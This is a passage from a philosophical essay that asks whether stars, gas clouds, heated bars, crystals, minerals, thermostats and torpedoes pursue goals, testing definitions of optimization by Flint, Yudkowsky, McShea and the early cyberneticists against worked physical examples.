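Suppose fusion speeds up for some reason, so that F is greater than L. The star gains energy, but the equation implies that K falls. The extra energy goes into expanding the star against gravity, and the expansion cools the gas. Fusion depends very steeply on temperature, so it slows down again. If fusion becomes too slow, the star contracts, heats up and fuses hydrogen faster. For a small deviation x of K from its balanced value,

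dx/dt = −(F′ − L′)x,

where F′ and L′ are the rates at which F and L increase with K. F′ is much the larger, so x shrinks toward zero, just as the bead's displacement did.

Treating the star as one lump with a single temperature is crude, but the mechanism is real. It works because pressure adjusts much faster than the star can gain or lose a significant part of its heat. For matter as dense as the Sun, the adjustment takes about an hour, according to the University of Maryland notes. The mechanism also requires a gas whose pressure rises with temperature. In a white dwarf, the very dense remnant of a star, pressure hardly depends on temperature, so extra heat does not make the matter expand and cool. If fusion starts there, it can speed up until the whole star explodes.

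An ordinary star thus has negative feedback, since a rise in its temperature causes changes that bring the temperature down. Tugby thought that requiring negative feedback would exclude the marble from goal-directed systems, but this requirement would not exclude the star. To exclude it, a theorist would also have to require, for example, a part that measures the temperature or a part that stores the value to which it should return. A star has neither, since gravity and pressure act throughout the gas, and the steady temperature is the one at which fusion and radiation balance.

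### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint sought one definition to cover computer programs, teams of builders and growing trees. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any state in a larger basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it. Flint considers the whole physical system, without assuming that one part of it does the optimizing.

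A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. A satellite does not qualify, because a small push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. (Flint later lists an orbiting satellite as an example of a repeating attractor, which is inconsistent with this verdict. An orbit without drag is not an attractor, and neither is the swing of a frictionless pendulum.) A tree also qualifies. Its target states are the many ways it could be fully grown, and it continues toward them after losing a branch, and sometimes even its whole trunk.

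A review posted under the essay objected that this is just the ordinary idea of an attractor, and that mentioning disturbances adds nothing. If a push leaves a system inside its basin of attraction, the system must still reach the target. This is correct for disturbances that change only the system's state, but a barrier across the valley changes where the ball will go from a given state. Flint's *robustness* covers both kinds of disturbance. It measures in how many ways and how strongly a system can be disturbed before it stops heading for its target.

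To show the difference, Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, the robot lifts it over. This system is more robust than the ball alone, and Flint imagines a continuous range of systems between the two. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing one bit of the robot's memory might disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

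*Duality* is the extent to which one can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but the tree is hard to divide this way because its DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and those cells are also part of what grows. Natural selection helps explain how trees came to exist, but it is not a part of this tree that makes it grow.

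*Retargetability* is whether a very small change to a system can make it converge just as robustly on a different outcome. A few changes to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the valley instead, but no such change will make the ball roll there by itself. Flint puts the tree in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. This is true only of a grown tree, since one small change to the DNA could have been enough when the tree was a single fertilised cell. A system's retargetability can therefore depend on when someone intervenes. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) studied robustness and retargetability in a world of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, hoping that very small examples would make them easier to study.

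### Measuring the cloud

A cloud above its Jeans mass is an optimizing system by Flint's definition if the target is that some of its gas ends up in stars. The target has to be about this broad because a disturbance can change how many stars form and where. It also needs a time limit, since stars run out of fuel. Flint allows for this by suggesting that one could judge a system only up to a stated time. *Defining optimization* likewise suggests that optimization can be a temporary feature of a system's path.

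The cloud can still collapse after some kinds of large disturbance. A cloud of 20 solar masses, with the temperature and density of the earlier example, will collapse even if a few solar masses of gas are moved from one side to the other. It stays above the threshold unless its density falls about fifteenfold or it warms to about 25 K. Even after such warming, the gas can cool and resume collapsing if the source of heat goes away before the gas disperses. But a faster spin, a stronger magnetic field or a change that keeps the heat in can stop the collapse, unless a process already under way happens to remove the obstacle. Like the marble, the cloud can reach the same end state after a large disturbance but can get past few obstacles.

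The cloud's duality is low. Every part of the gas attracts the other parts and is attracted by them, so the cloud can't be divided into a part that does the collapsing and a part that undergoes it. In this respect it resembles the tree. Many people would say that a tree grows toward the light in order to get more of it but would not say anything similar about the cloud, so their reason can't be that the tree has a separate controlling part.

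Retargetability is also low. A tiny change in a turbulent gas can grow until it affects the positions of whole clumps, so moving a few molecules now might determine where a star forms a million years later. This is not retargeting in Flint's sense, because the cloud does not converge on the new position, and another tiny change would shift the star again. The cloud robustly produces dense, hot balls of gas, and no small change will make it produce rings or spread evenly through space instead.

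### Black holes and redrawn boundaries

One reader of the essay, citing an example from Ramana Kumar, asked whether adding a huge black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for having a huge black hole in its middle. Flint agreed that it does, and said the same would be true of a large planet placed near several small ones if they all eventually merged. Flint compared the black hole to a ball rolling downhill, added that it doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concluded that the definition is not yet a good account of agency.

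Flint conceded too much about the galaxy. A black hole attracts distant stars no more strongly than any other object of the same mass. Most stars in a galaxy are in orbit, like Flint's satellite, and adding a mass at the centre changes their orbits without making them fall in. A star can reach the black hole only if something removes nearly all of its sideways motion, and for most stars nothing does so on any ordinary timescale. But the objection doesn't depend on the galaxy, because the collapsing cloud really does what Kumar's galaxy was supposed to do, and it satisfies the definition.

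One could accept the result and say that gravity optimizes, but weakly. A commenter in the online discussion *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target* takes this view, arguing that gravity minimizes the distance between masses but has very limited ways of arranging things to do so. The reply is reasonable, but "weakly" needs defining. If strength is the amount of matter moved, gravity is far stronger than any animal, but if it is the smallness of the target set, the answer depends on how one counts states. The commenter's point is about obstacles. Gravity leaves many masses far apart because it cannot get them past whatever keeps them there. A scale that ranked the cloud below a bacterium would therefore have to measure something like performance in detour tests as well as convergence.

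Another reader objected that whether something counts as an optimizing system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Flint's satellite does not return to its orbit after a push, so it is not an optimizing system with that orbit as its target. But in a low orbit, thin air slows the satellite until it falls into the denser atmosphere, and the satellite and the air together are an optimizing system with this fall as the target. If the satellite has a rocket that corrects its course, the satellite and the rocket form a system that has the orbit as its target and air drag as a disturbance, but when the fall is the target, the air is part of the system and the rocket is the disturbance.

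Part of this is harmless. A system can converge on one outcome and not on another, so calling it an optimizing system requires naming the target. Deciding what counts as a disturbance is more troublesome, because the satellite, the air and the rocket behave the same way under both descriptions. For the cloud, even convergence depends on the description. The gas alone loses much of the information about how it began, since clouds of different shapes become similar stars. But a fully detailed description of the gas and all the light it emits still records the different beginnings. Under that description, by Liouville's theorem, the set of possible states keeps its volume and never shrinks toward a small target. So the optimizing system is the gas described without its light.

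As the bead example showed, there is no fact about whether a system converges until someone chooses the variables. That is acceptable for an attractor, which belongs to a chosen description, but harder to accept for a goal, because a woodpecker doesn't stop hunting grubs when an observer decides to treat the tree as part of the system.

### Magnets under a table

Retargetability seems to solve this problem, because it separates the robot from the ball, the cloud and the galaxy. The idea came up before Flint's essay, in an online argument about whether water flowing downhill optimizes anything. One participant said that it does not, because it is hard to see how anyone could change what "downhill" means for the water. But they allowed that iron balls rolling on a table with movable magnets underneath might count as optimizing.

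These balls are a serious problem for the proposal. When someone moves the magnets, the balls gather in a new place just as reliably as before. If the magnets are electromagnets controlled by a computer, changing one bit in its memory is enough to change where the balls gather. The set-up is therefore as retargetable as the robot. But each ball still rolls wherever the pull on it leads, like a marble in a bowl. If someone puts a short fence in front of a magnet, a ball that rolls straight into the middle of the fence stays there, like James's filings against the card. If anything here pursues an outcome, the person who arranges the magnets is a better candidate than the balls.

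A system also doesn't have to be retargetable to pursue an outcome. The faulty robot from the discussion of value, which pushes pebbles onto one paving stone, could be as big as a house and run on heavy gears, with the shape of its largest gear fixing which stone it uses. Nobody could then change the stone without rebuilding much of the machine, but it would still push a pebble away from the stone to get around a fence. It would be useful for an engineer to know that the target is hard to change, but that difficulty would not make the machine any more like a marble.

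The boundary objection also applies here. If the computer's memory is part of the system, changing a bit moves the system from one basin of attraction to another. Flint describes retargeting in much this way. A ball in a landscape with two valleys can also change basins if someone pushes it over the ridge. The robot differs because a tiny push on the right bit of memory is enough, wherever the ball is. If an observer draws the boundary to exclude the memory, changing the bit becomes an outside influence, like moving a magnet or tilting the valley. Retargetability therefore depends on the same choice of boundary that it was supposed to make unimportant.

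## Crystals, minerals and heat spreading through a metal bar

If someone heats one or more parts of an iron bar and then insulates it completely, its temperature evens out, wherever the hot parts were. Ernst Mayr called processes that reach an end state through physical law alone *teleomatic*. One of his examples, as Babcock and McShea (2023) recall in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, is a piece of hot iron that cools.

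The temperature T at a distance x along the bar obeys

∂T/∂t = D · ∂²T/∂x²,

where D measures how fast heat spreads in the metal. The right-hand side is positive where a point is colder than the average of its neighbours and negative where it is hotter. Any starting pattern is a sum of waves, and a wave with n half-wavelengths along a bar of length L fades in proportion to e^(−n²π²Dt/L²). In a 30-centimetre iron bar, even the slowest wave, which is hot at one end and cold at the other, shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in under seven minutes. If the ends start 20 degrees above and below the average, they are about 0.002 degrees away from it after an hour.

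The bar shows plasticity, because every uneven pattern of temperature fades, and persistence, because a new pattern fades too if someone moves heat from one part to another. Heat also gets past some obstacles. It flows around the end of a saw cut halfway through the bar, whereas James's filings stay pressed against their card. But this does not count as a detour under the detour test, because the average squared difference from the mean temperature falls the whole time, with or without the cut. The bar never becomes less even in order to become more even later. If the cut goes all the way through and the gap insulates perfectly, each piece settles at its own temperature.

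### How small a target is evenness?

Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires the target set to be small compared with the basin of attraction. A single even temperature seems a tiny target if one counts the possible temperature patterns, but not if one counts the arrangements of energy among the atoms.

Moore and Schroeder (1997), in *A different approach to introducing statistical mechanics*, use a model whose states can be counted by hand. Two blocks each contain three oscillators, and each oscillator can hold any whole number of units of energy. The blocks share six units. A *microstate* gives the energy of every oscillator, while a *macrostate* gives only the energy of each block. The left block can hold from zero to six units, so there are seven macrostates. They contain 28, 63, 90, 100, 90, 63 and 28 microstates, or 462 altogether. Moore and Schroeder make the standard assumption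 that all microstates are equally likely in the long run, so the blocks spend most of their time close to an even split.

Suppose the target is a nearly even split, with two, three or four units on the left. We can measure how small the target is in bits, the number of times we would have to halve the set of possibilities to get down to it. Three of the seven splits qualify, which gives log₂(7/3) = 1.22 bits. But these three splits contain 280 of the 462 microstates, so counting microstates instead gives only log₂(462/280) = 0.72 bits.

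The two answers differ more as the system grows. Moore and Schroeder also consider blocks with 300 and 200 oscillators that share 100 units of energy. Energy spread evenly over the oscillators puts 60 units in the larger block, and this split has more than 10³³ times as many microstates as the one that leaves the larger block empty. The splits with 50 to 70 units in the larger block are about a fifth of the possible splits but contain about 95 per cent of the microstates, so they are a target of 2.3 bits if one counts splits and 0.07 bits if one counts microstates. In an ordinary piece of metal, random fluctuations shift the split by only about one part in 10¹¹. A band of splits a billionth as wide as the full range therefore contains practically every microstate, which makes it a target of 30 bits by the first count and practically zero by the second.

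The bar evens out because nearly even splits of energy outnumber the others and because its atoms pass energy to their neighbours. If a perfect insulator separated the two blocks, nearly even splits would still outnumber the others, but the energy would stay where it was. For a gas, *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* gives the share of possible states that lie outside equilibrium as roughly 10 to the power of −10²⁰. *Reconceptualising equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics and characterising its existence* (2015) warns against concluding that a system reaches equilibrium because so few of its possible states lie outside it.

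A good reason to prefer counting microstates comes from *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, which argues that a "smaller" target should mean a less probable one, because a system that moves into a more probable set was likely to end up there anyway. Suppose a heat pump forces all six units into the left block. Counting splits makes this target and a perfectly even split equally hard to reach, at 2.8 bits each. Counting microstates gives 4.0 bits for the pump's target and 2.2 for the even split, which fits the fact that only the first needs a pump.

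However, Liouville's theorem implies that nothing narrows the possibilities if this count covers the whole world. Daniel C explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that an agent can narrow them only for a part of the world, for example by releasing heat into the rest. A builder who turns scattered bricks into a house also warms the air, and the total entropy (a constant times the logarithm of the number of microstates) rises, as it does in the bar. We can say that the builder has hit a small target only if we count arrangements of bricks and ignore arrangements of air molecules.

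Physicists make a similar choice when they define equilibrium. *Boltzmann equilibrium* is the macrostate that contains nearly all the microstates. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) stresses that this definition depends on a particular division into macrostates, which comes from the physical theory's large-scale variables.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this kind of counting into a general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how large any set of outcomes is. The optimization power behind an outcome is

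log₂(size of the set of all outcomes / size of the set ranked at least as high as the actual one).

Getting the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes therefore takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If we rank energy splits by how even they are, a process that leaves the small blocks with two units on one side and four on the other gets the 0.72 or 1.22 bits calculated above, depending on how we measure size.

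Yudkowsky recognised that the choice of variables matters. People care about some variables and not others, such as the waste heat from their brains, and they can move entropy from the variables they care about into the ones they don't. Yudkowsky adds that if people's preferences covered everything equally, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization.

The answer also depends on what the observer already expects. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair imagines space probes that land all over a cloudy planet and then roll together into clusters. This is surprising only to someone who doesn't know that the ground is full of craters. Altair counts the rolling as optimization and accepts that optimization can't always be measured objectively. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that working out what would happen by default is "the entire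 problem", because it already involves knowing which outcomes are hard to reach.

Dummy variables cause a further difficulty. Suppose someone adds 100 imaginary switches to the description of the bar, along with a rule that sets each switch to zero at every step. There are now 2¹⁰⁰ times as many starting states but no more final states, so the bar seems to gain 100 bits of optimization power. The same trick works for any system. Requiring the simplest adequate description would remove the switches, but observers may disagree about which description is simplest.

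Requiring simplicity also doesn't solve the problem of real variables that are easy to reset. A program that fills a gigabyte of memory with zeros hits a target of eight billion bits. A chess player who makes 40 moves, choosing from about 30 options each time, hits a target of at most about 200 bits. If bits measured how strongly something pursues an outcome, the program would be pursuing its outcome far more strongly than the chess player.

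Besides the number, Yudkowsky uses a test to decide when to speak of goals. Calling something an optimizer must help to predict it, and there must be no better description that makes talk of optimization unnecessary. A coin that always lands heads can be predicted without saying that it wants to land heads. The bar fails the test because the heat equation gives its temperature at every point and every moment. But Yudkowsky points out that the test depends on what an observer knows and can calculate. A powerful enough mind could predict a human being from the workings of the brain, without mentioning the human's goals. The test therefore belongs with the interpretive accounts and shares their difficulty that whether a system has goals seems to depend on the observer.

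### How ice gets started

The bar has only one resting state for a given amount of energy. Crystals are a harder case because a liquid can settle into several solid forms and may have to cross an energy barrier to reach any of them.

At a fixed temperature and pressure, a material tends toward the state with the lowest *free energy*, a quantity that combines energy and entropy. Below its melting point, ice has a lower free energy than liquid water. Ice is more orderly than water, but freezing releases heat, which increases the surroundings' microstates by more than freezing reduces the water's. The total number of microstates therefore rises, as it does when the temperature evens out along the bar.

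Very pure water can nevertheless stay liquid far below 0 °C. A small cluster of ice has a surface, and a surface costs free energy. If the cluster is a ball of radius r, then forming it changes the free energy by

ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg,

where γ is the cost of each unit of surface and Δg is the gain from each unit of volume that freezes. For a small ball the surface term is larger, so adding molecules *raises* the free energy. The volume term wins once r is greater than

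r* = 2γ/Δg,

which is the critical radius. The height of the barrier at that radius is

ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²).

Sanz, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation*, placed balls of ice in simulated water and looked for the temperature at which they neither grew nor melted. At 34.5 degrees below the melting point, the critical ball contained about 600 molecules. Their results imply that γ is 0.0236 joules per square metre and Δg is about 2.8 × 10⁷ joules per cubic metre, so

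r* = 2 × 0.0236 / (2.8 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ metres,

or 1.7 nanometres. The barrier is about 85 times kT, the typical energy of random molecular motion. The chance of a fluctuation this large at a given place and moment is in the region of e⁻⁸⁵, or one in 10³⁷, but a glass of water contains a great many molecules, and they move very fast.

At 14.5 degrees below melting, the critical ball has nearly 8,000 molecules and the barrier is almost six times as high. Sanz and colleagues conclude that at less than 20 degrees below melting, no critical ball would have formed unaided in all the water on Earth during the age of the universe. Ponds freeze in mild frosts because ice forms more easily on dust and other surfaces.

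The formula treats the cluster as a smooth sphere, which is not always accurate. According to *Structural transformation in supercooled water controls the crystallization rate of ice* (2011), the critical clusters at 205 K are not compact, so the surface adds less free energy than the formula implies. The idea of a ridge between two basins still fits simulations well. *Homogeneous ice nucleation evaluated for several water models* (2014) simulated a cluster of about 600 molecules 30 times at its critical temperature, and the cluster melted in about half of the runs and grew in the rest.

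The free energy of pure water must therefore rise before it can fall during freezing. Random motion causes this rise, which is not a response to the barrier, even though it resembles Romeo's walk along the wall more than the bead's motion in syrup. Small icy clusters also form and break up slightly above the melting point, where ice is not stable. Below the melting point, the same random motion continues and occasionally carries a cluster past the critical size.

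### Stuck in a less stable form

In 1897 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed what became known as the step rule, or rule of stages. When a substance can form several kinds of crystal, the less stable kinds, which have higher free energy, tend to appear first and are then replaced by more stable ones. The formula for the barrier suggests why. A less stable crystal often resembles the liquid more closely, so it has a lower surface energy, and the barrier depends on the cube of that energy. If a less stable form has half the surface energy of the stable one and two thirds of its free-energy gain, its barrier is only about 28 per cent as high.

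The rule has exceptions. Sulfur follows the rule when crystallising from solution, but *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages* (2011) lists cases that do not, including the crystallisation of some amino acids and the simulated freezing of carbon dioxide. *Nucleation of a stable solid from melt* (2013) describes conditions in which the whole melt first turns into a less stable solid, and others in which the stable solid forms directly.

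A material can stay stuck in a less stable crystal form for a very long time. At everyday pressures graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds do not turn into graphite on any human timescale. A liquid can also get stuck before it forms a crystal at all. If it cools quickly enough, its molecules move too slowly to arrange themselves into a crystal, and it becomes a glass. Obsidian, a natural glass, can stay in this state for millions of years.

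Some trapped crystals do escape. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, watched a peptide, a chain of seven amino acids, form flat crystals on graphite. At one concentration, the less stable form appeared within 6 minutes and the stable one after about 31. These crystals start as single rows, which don't face the usual kind of free-energy barrier, so Chen and colleagues attribute the order of appearance to how fast each form assembles. At a higher concentration, the less stable form covered the whole surface in about 10 minutes. The stable form grew only on bare graphite, so this should have blocked it, yet after about 19 hours only the stable form remained.

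The less stable crystal filled the surface, then its molecules went back into solution and the stable crystal grew. This retreat had two stages, and neither was a way of getting around the obstacle, although the case seems to pass the detour test. Molecules attach to and detach from the ends of the rows all the time, whether or not anything is blocked, and this opened small gaps at the boundaries and defects of the less stable crystal. The large-scale retreat came later, when the stable form had started growing in those gaps and was already past the obstacle. Its growth took peptide out of the solution, which made the less stable form dissolve.

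Peptide crystals can reach the stable form this way because the gaps are large enough and open often enough. When the necessary fluctuation is too rare, as in diamond, nothing makes fluctuations more frequent or directs them toward another route. The frog under the upturned jar also explores, but it changes its behavior when it hits the glass.

### McShea's field theory

Some researchers conclude from cases like these that goal-directedness is widespread and comes in degrees. The biologist Daniel McShea has developed this idea since 2012 under the name *field theory*. In this theory, a goal-directed thing moves or changes inside a larger physical structure, called a *field*, that directs it from outside. The field has to extend over an area and stay fairly stable while the thing moves.

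McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, gives the example of a sea turtle that returns to the beach where it hatched. If a current carries the turtle off course, the turtle can still use the Earth's magnetic field to find the direction home. It needs a complicated nervous system to use this information, but its brain alone could not provide it. In McShea's view, this explains both persistence and plasticity, because the field is present wherever the turtle starts or drifts. It also removes the old puzzle of how a future goal could cause present behaviour, since the cause is a field that exists now.

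McShea uses "field" broadly. A line of markers that guides ships into a harbour is a field, and so is the skin of a balloon, which carries the gas inside along when someone moves the balloon. A billiard ball that hits another ball is not a field, because it acts at only one place. The effect of a field also depends on what is in it. A neon sign may draw drivers to a restaurant, attract moths to the sign itself and keep coyotes away from both.

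McShea presents the theory as an empirical claim that all known goal-directed systems have this structure, not as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal. One could build a car that followed a fixed list of turns without outside guidance, but a single small error would send it to the wrong place. The claim is plausible for many cases of steering, but it leaves open whether systems without goals also have this structure. McShea accepts that a ball in a bowl has it, with gravity as its field, and counts the ball as goal-directed in a very simple way.

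The iron bar shows that McShea's theory needs to define more clearly which systems are goal-directed. McShea counts thermodynamic gradients as fields but excludes trends that result purely from probability. Heat flows down a gradient, but an even temperature is also overwhelmingly the most probable state. In a wrapped bar, the gradient lies inside the bar and disappears as fast as the heat spreads, so it doesn't seem to meet the requirement of stability. If the same bar cools in a large, cold room, the room is external, extended and stable. The bar then apparently qualifies as goal-directed, which is an odd result because the only change was to unwrap it and let it cool in the room.

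### Minerals

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock applies field theory to the history of minerals in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (2023). Robert Hazen and other mineralogists proposed in 2008 that minerals have evolved. The clouds of gas and dust from which stars and planets form contain only about a dozen minerals. As this material clumps together, heat and water turn those minerals into roughly 250 different ones, which are found in meteorites. Later processes, some involving living things, brought the number on Earth to around 5,000.

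Babcock argues that the early steps are persistent and plastic because the clumping leads to roughly the same 250 minerals wherever the original grains started and whatever disturbed them. Thousands of other chemical combinations were possible, so he thinks the process was more likely guided by fields, meaning large-scale conditions of temperature, pressure and composition, than by chance. He adds that minerals undergo a simple kind of selection because some last longer than others, much as waves on a beach wear away soft rocks before hard ones.

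The geologist Minik Rosing objected to the idea of mineral evolution, arguing that minerals, unlike living species, do not pass on information and that the same minerals reappear whenever the same conditions return. Babcock mentions this objection in a note but does not answer it in detail. The objection is awkward for him because the repetition he offers as evidence of plasticity would also be expected if each mineral formed wherever it was stable or easy to form. The repetition supports the view that young planetary systems have attractors in the space of possible minerals, but not that they pursue anything.

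Babcock's best example of a useful trait is also doubtful. The crystal structure of quartz changes at 573 °C, and he calls this change functional because it lets the quartz persist as quartz while other minerals break down. But it persists only because mineralogists call both structures "quartz". At about 870 °C, the stable arrangement of the same atoms becomes one they call tridymite, so by that standard the quartz is gone. Nothing about the atoms justifies saying that the quartz survives the first change but not the second.

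### Does a matter of degree rescue the concept?

A better argument for the view concerns predictability. Nagel and Mayr both treated the rock and the marble as special because physical laws explain their behavior so directly. Babcock asks us to imagine that scientists discover a law that predicts the food-seeking of microbes almost perfectly. The microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave just as before, so it would be strange to conclude that they had never sought food. This is a good reason not to use predictability to distinguish goal pursuit from other physical processes, but it doesn't show that nothing else distinguishes them.

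On McShea's account, simpler versions of goal-directedness already existed in the chemistry that came before life. Goal-directedness therefore also didn't have to appear from nothing when life began, as it must have if only living things can have goals.

The obvious objection, which Nagel raised, is that a term that applies to falling rocks no longer distinguishes anything. Babcock recognises that critics will find the theory too permissive, and he cites a related warning from the philosopher Justin Garson that if one revises a word such as "function" far enough, it becomes unclear whether one is still discussing the same subject. McShea grants that his account may seem deflationary and may even have missed something. One of his replies is that the deflation could be correct, and that there may be less to goal-directedness than people suppose.

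His main reply is that goal-directedness has degrees. This answers the simplest form of the objection, since every object has a temperature and the concept is still useful because we can measure and compare temperatures. But a matter of degree needs a scale, and the proposed scales disagree. Babcock suggests that a thing is more goal-directed the farther it can stray from its path and still return. He therefore puts a falling rock at the bottom, a ball in a bowl slightly above it, a hurricane higher and mineral species perhaps higher still. Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity rewards the shortest route, so the rock would get an excellent score. Babcock's scale would also rank a marble in a wide dish above one in a teacup, because it can stray farther and still return, even though it is no closer to having a goal.

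McShea agrees that the existing measures are incomplete and suggests adding two more: the complexity of the field and how precisely the object inside it can follow it. These might rank the turtle well above the marble, but they would not obviously separate the turtle from a mineral that forms only at particular combinations of temperature, pressure and chemistry.

He also suggests that organisms differ because they contain fields within fields, which they use to direct their own parts from inside. This would be a difference in structure as well as degree, and a reason to separate the turtle from the rock and the marble. But the collapsing gas cloud fits the description surprisingly well, because the gas's own gravity pulls it inward.

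## Thermostats, steam-engine governors and homing torpedoes

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to an essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the essay, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed that some machines have purposes because of negative feedback from a goal.

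*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown object. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the thing reaches a "definite correlation" in space or time with something else, and random otherwise. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful by this definition. A machine designed for a purpose may not be, since a clock has no final condition toward which it moves and people can fire a gun at random.

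Some purposeful behaviour is not corrected once it starts. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike. The torpedo keeps correcting its course using signals from the ship, and the essay reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

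The essay is not quite consistent, since it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would exclude the snake's strike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the snake needs a signal only to start the strike, whereas the torpedo needs signals throughout its course.

Feedback can also make behaviour worse. A machine that overshoots while following a light may correct too hard, overshoot further on the other side and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to cerebellar disease, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in such movements.

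### Inside the loop

A thermostat has a sensor that responds to the room's temperature, a reference value that somebody sets on a dial, and an actuator, the heater. A comparator subtracts the sensed temperature from the reference value, and the difference, called the error, controls the heater.

James Watt's governor of 1788 does the same job for a steam engine with fewer parts. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes two metal balls that hang from a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they sink and the valve opens. The balls hang at a depth of g/ω² below their pivot, where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. This depth is 24.8 centimetres at 60 turns a minute and 22.5 at 63, so a small change in speed moves the linkage by more than two centimetres. The balls are the sensor and the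 valve is the actuator, but no part stores the reference speed, which depends on how the builder connected the balls to the valve.

To see how well such a loop works, suppose that a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The heater supplies 6 kilowatts for every degree by which the house is colder than the dial setting. (Many household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, which makes the arithmetic messier.) If r is the setting and T₀ the outdoor temperature, the indoor temperature T settles where heating equals loss:

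6(r − T) = 0.2(T − T₀), so T = (30r + T₀)/31.

With the thermostat set to 20 °C and an outdoor temperature of 10 °C, the house settles at 19.68 °C and the heater runs at 1.94 kilowatts. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0 °C and the heater's output stays the same, the house cools by 10 degrees. If the thermostat adjusts the heater, its output rises to 3.87 kilowatts and the house cools by only 0.32 degrees, to 19.35 °C.

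The ratio of 6 to 0.2, which is 30, is the *loop gain*, and a disturbance has only 1/(1 + 30) of its usual effect, or about 3 per cent. William Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to psychology, reports in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that volunteers who used a stick to steady a bar of light on a screen typically had loop gains of at least 30. A loop can also remove the last 3 per cent of a steady disturbance's effect if the heater's power keeps rising for as long as the house is too cold, because the power then stops changing only when the error is zero.

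### What the marble lacks

Let x be the difference between the indoor temperature and the value at which it will settle. If the house needs 10,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree, then

dx/dt = −(6.2/10,000)x,

with time in seconds. This is the equation of the bead in syrup, and x shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in about 27 minutes. If the heater runs at a fixed power instead, the equation has the same form but the process takes about 14 hours. The house is thus already an equilibrium system, and the thermostat makes it return faster and to a warmer place. As with Nagel's kidneys and muscles, any deeper difference must lie in how the correction comes about.

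One candidate for the difference is the source of the corrective energy. A push that moves a marble up the side of a bowl supplies the energy that brings it back, while a thermostat's heater uses fuel that the cold weather did not provide. The marble is therefore passive under the 1943 classification and cannot be purposeful. However, the self-regulating star burns its own fuel and would count as active, while some feedback devices would count as passive. One example is the fantail, a small side wheel that kept eighteenth-century windmills facing the wind. When the wind shifted, it turned the fantail, which rotated the mill. The disturbance supplied all the energy for its own correction, yet the fantail controlled the mill's direction just as a motor would have.

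A separate signal is a better criterion for distinguishing goal pursuit from physical attractors. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* supports it, holding that energy was irrelevant and that information went around the loop. A lake that drains faster when it is full keeps its level fairly steady, and so does a toilet tank, where a float rises with the water and closes a valve. But holding the float up by hand can keep the tank empty, because the valve responds to the float and not to the water. Similarly, a candle under a thermostat leaves the house cold, and a noisy decoy draws a torpedo away from a ship. The lake, the marble and the star have no separate signal to interfere with.

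The star is therefore a counterexample to a definition that requires only negative feedback, but not to one that also requires a separate signal. This requirement does more than exclude stars, because a system with a separate signal can be wrong about the outcome, as Romeo can be wrong about where Juliet is. The line is still not sharp, since the signal in a toilet tank is just the position of a plastic float.

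The adjustable reference value is less useful for separating goal pursuit from physical attractors. Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, treats the reference and the disturbance as the two independent variables of a loop. In the example, turning the dial up by one degree warms the house by 0.97 degrees, while one extra degree outdoors warms it by only 0.03. But the marble shows the same contrast. Sliding the bowl a centimetre to the left moves the marble's resting place by a centimetre, while a light, steady breeze hardly shifts it. A governor also keeps regulating if its builder welds the linkage so that nobody can change the set speed.

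Even with all three features, these machines do poorly on the detour test. The thermostat never makes the house colder in order to make it warmer. A simple homing torpedo that detects the noise of its target ship behind a breakwater steers straight at the noise and hits the wall. Its feedback loop can only reduce the angle between its course and the noise, and getting around the wall would require increasing that angle for a while. If going around an obstacle is what makes Romeo different from the filings, negative feedback alone is not enough to produce that difference.

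### Taylor's criticisms and the reply

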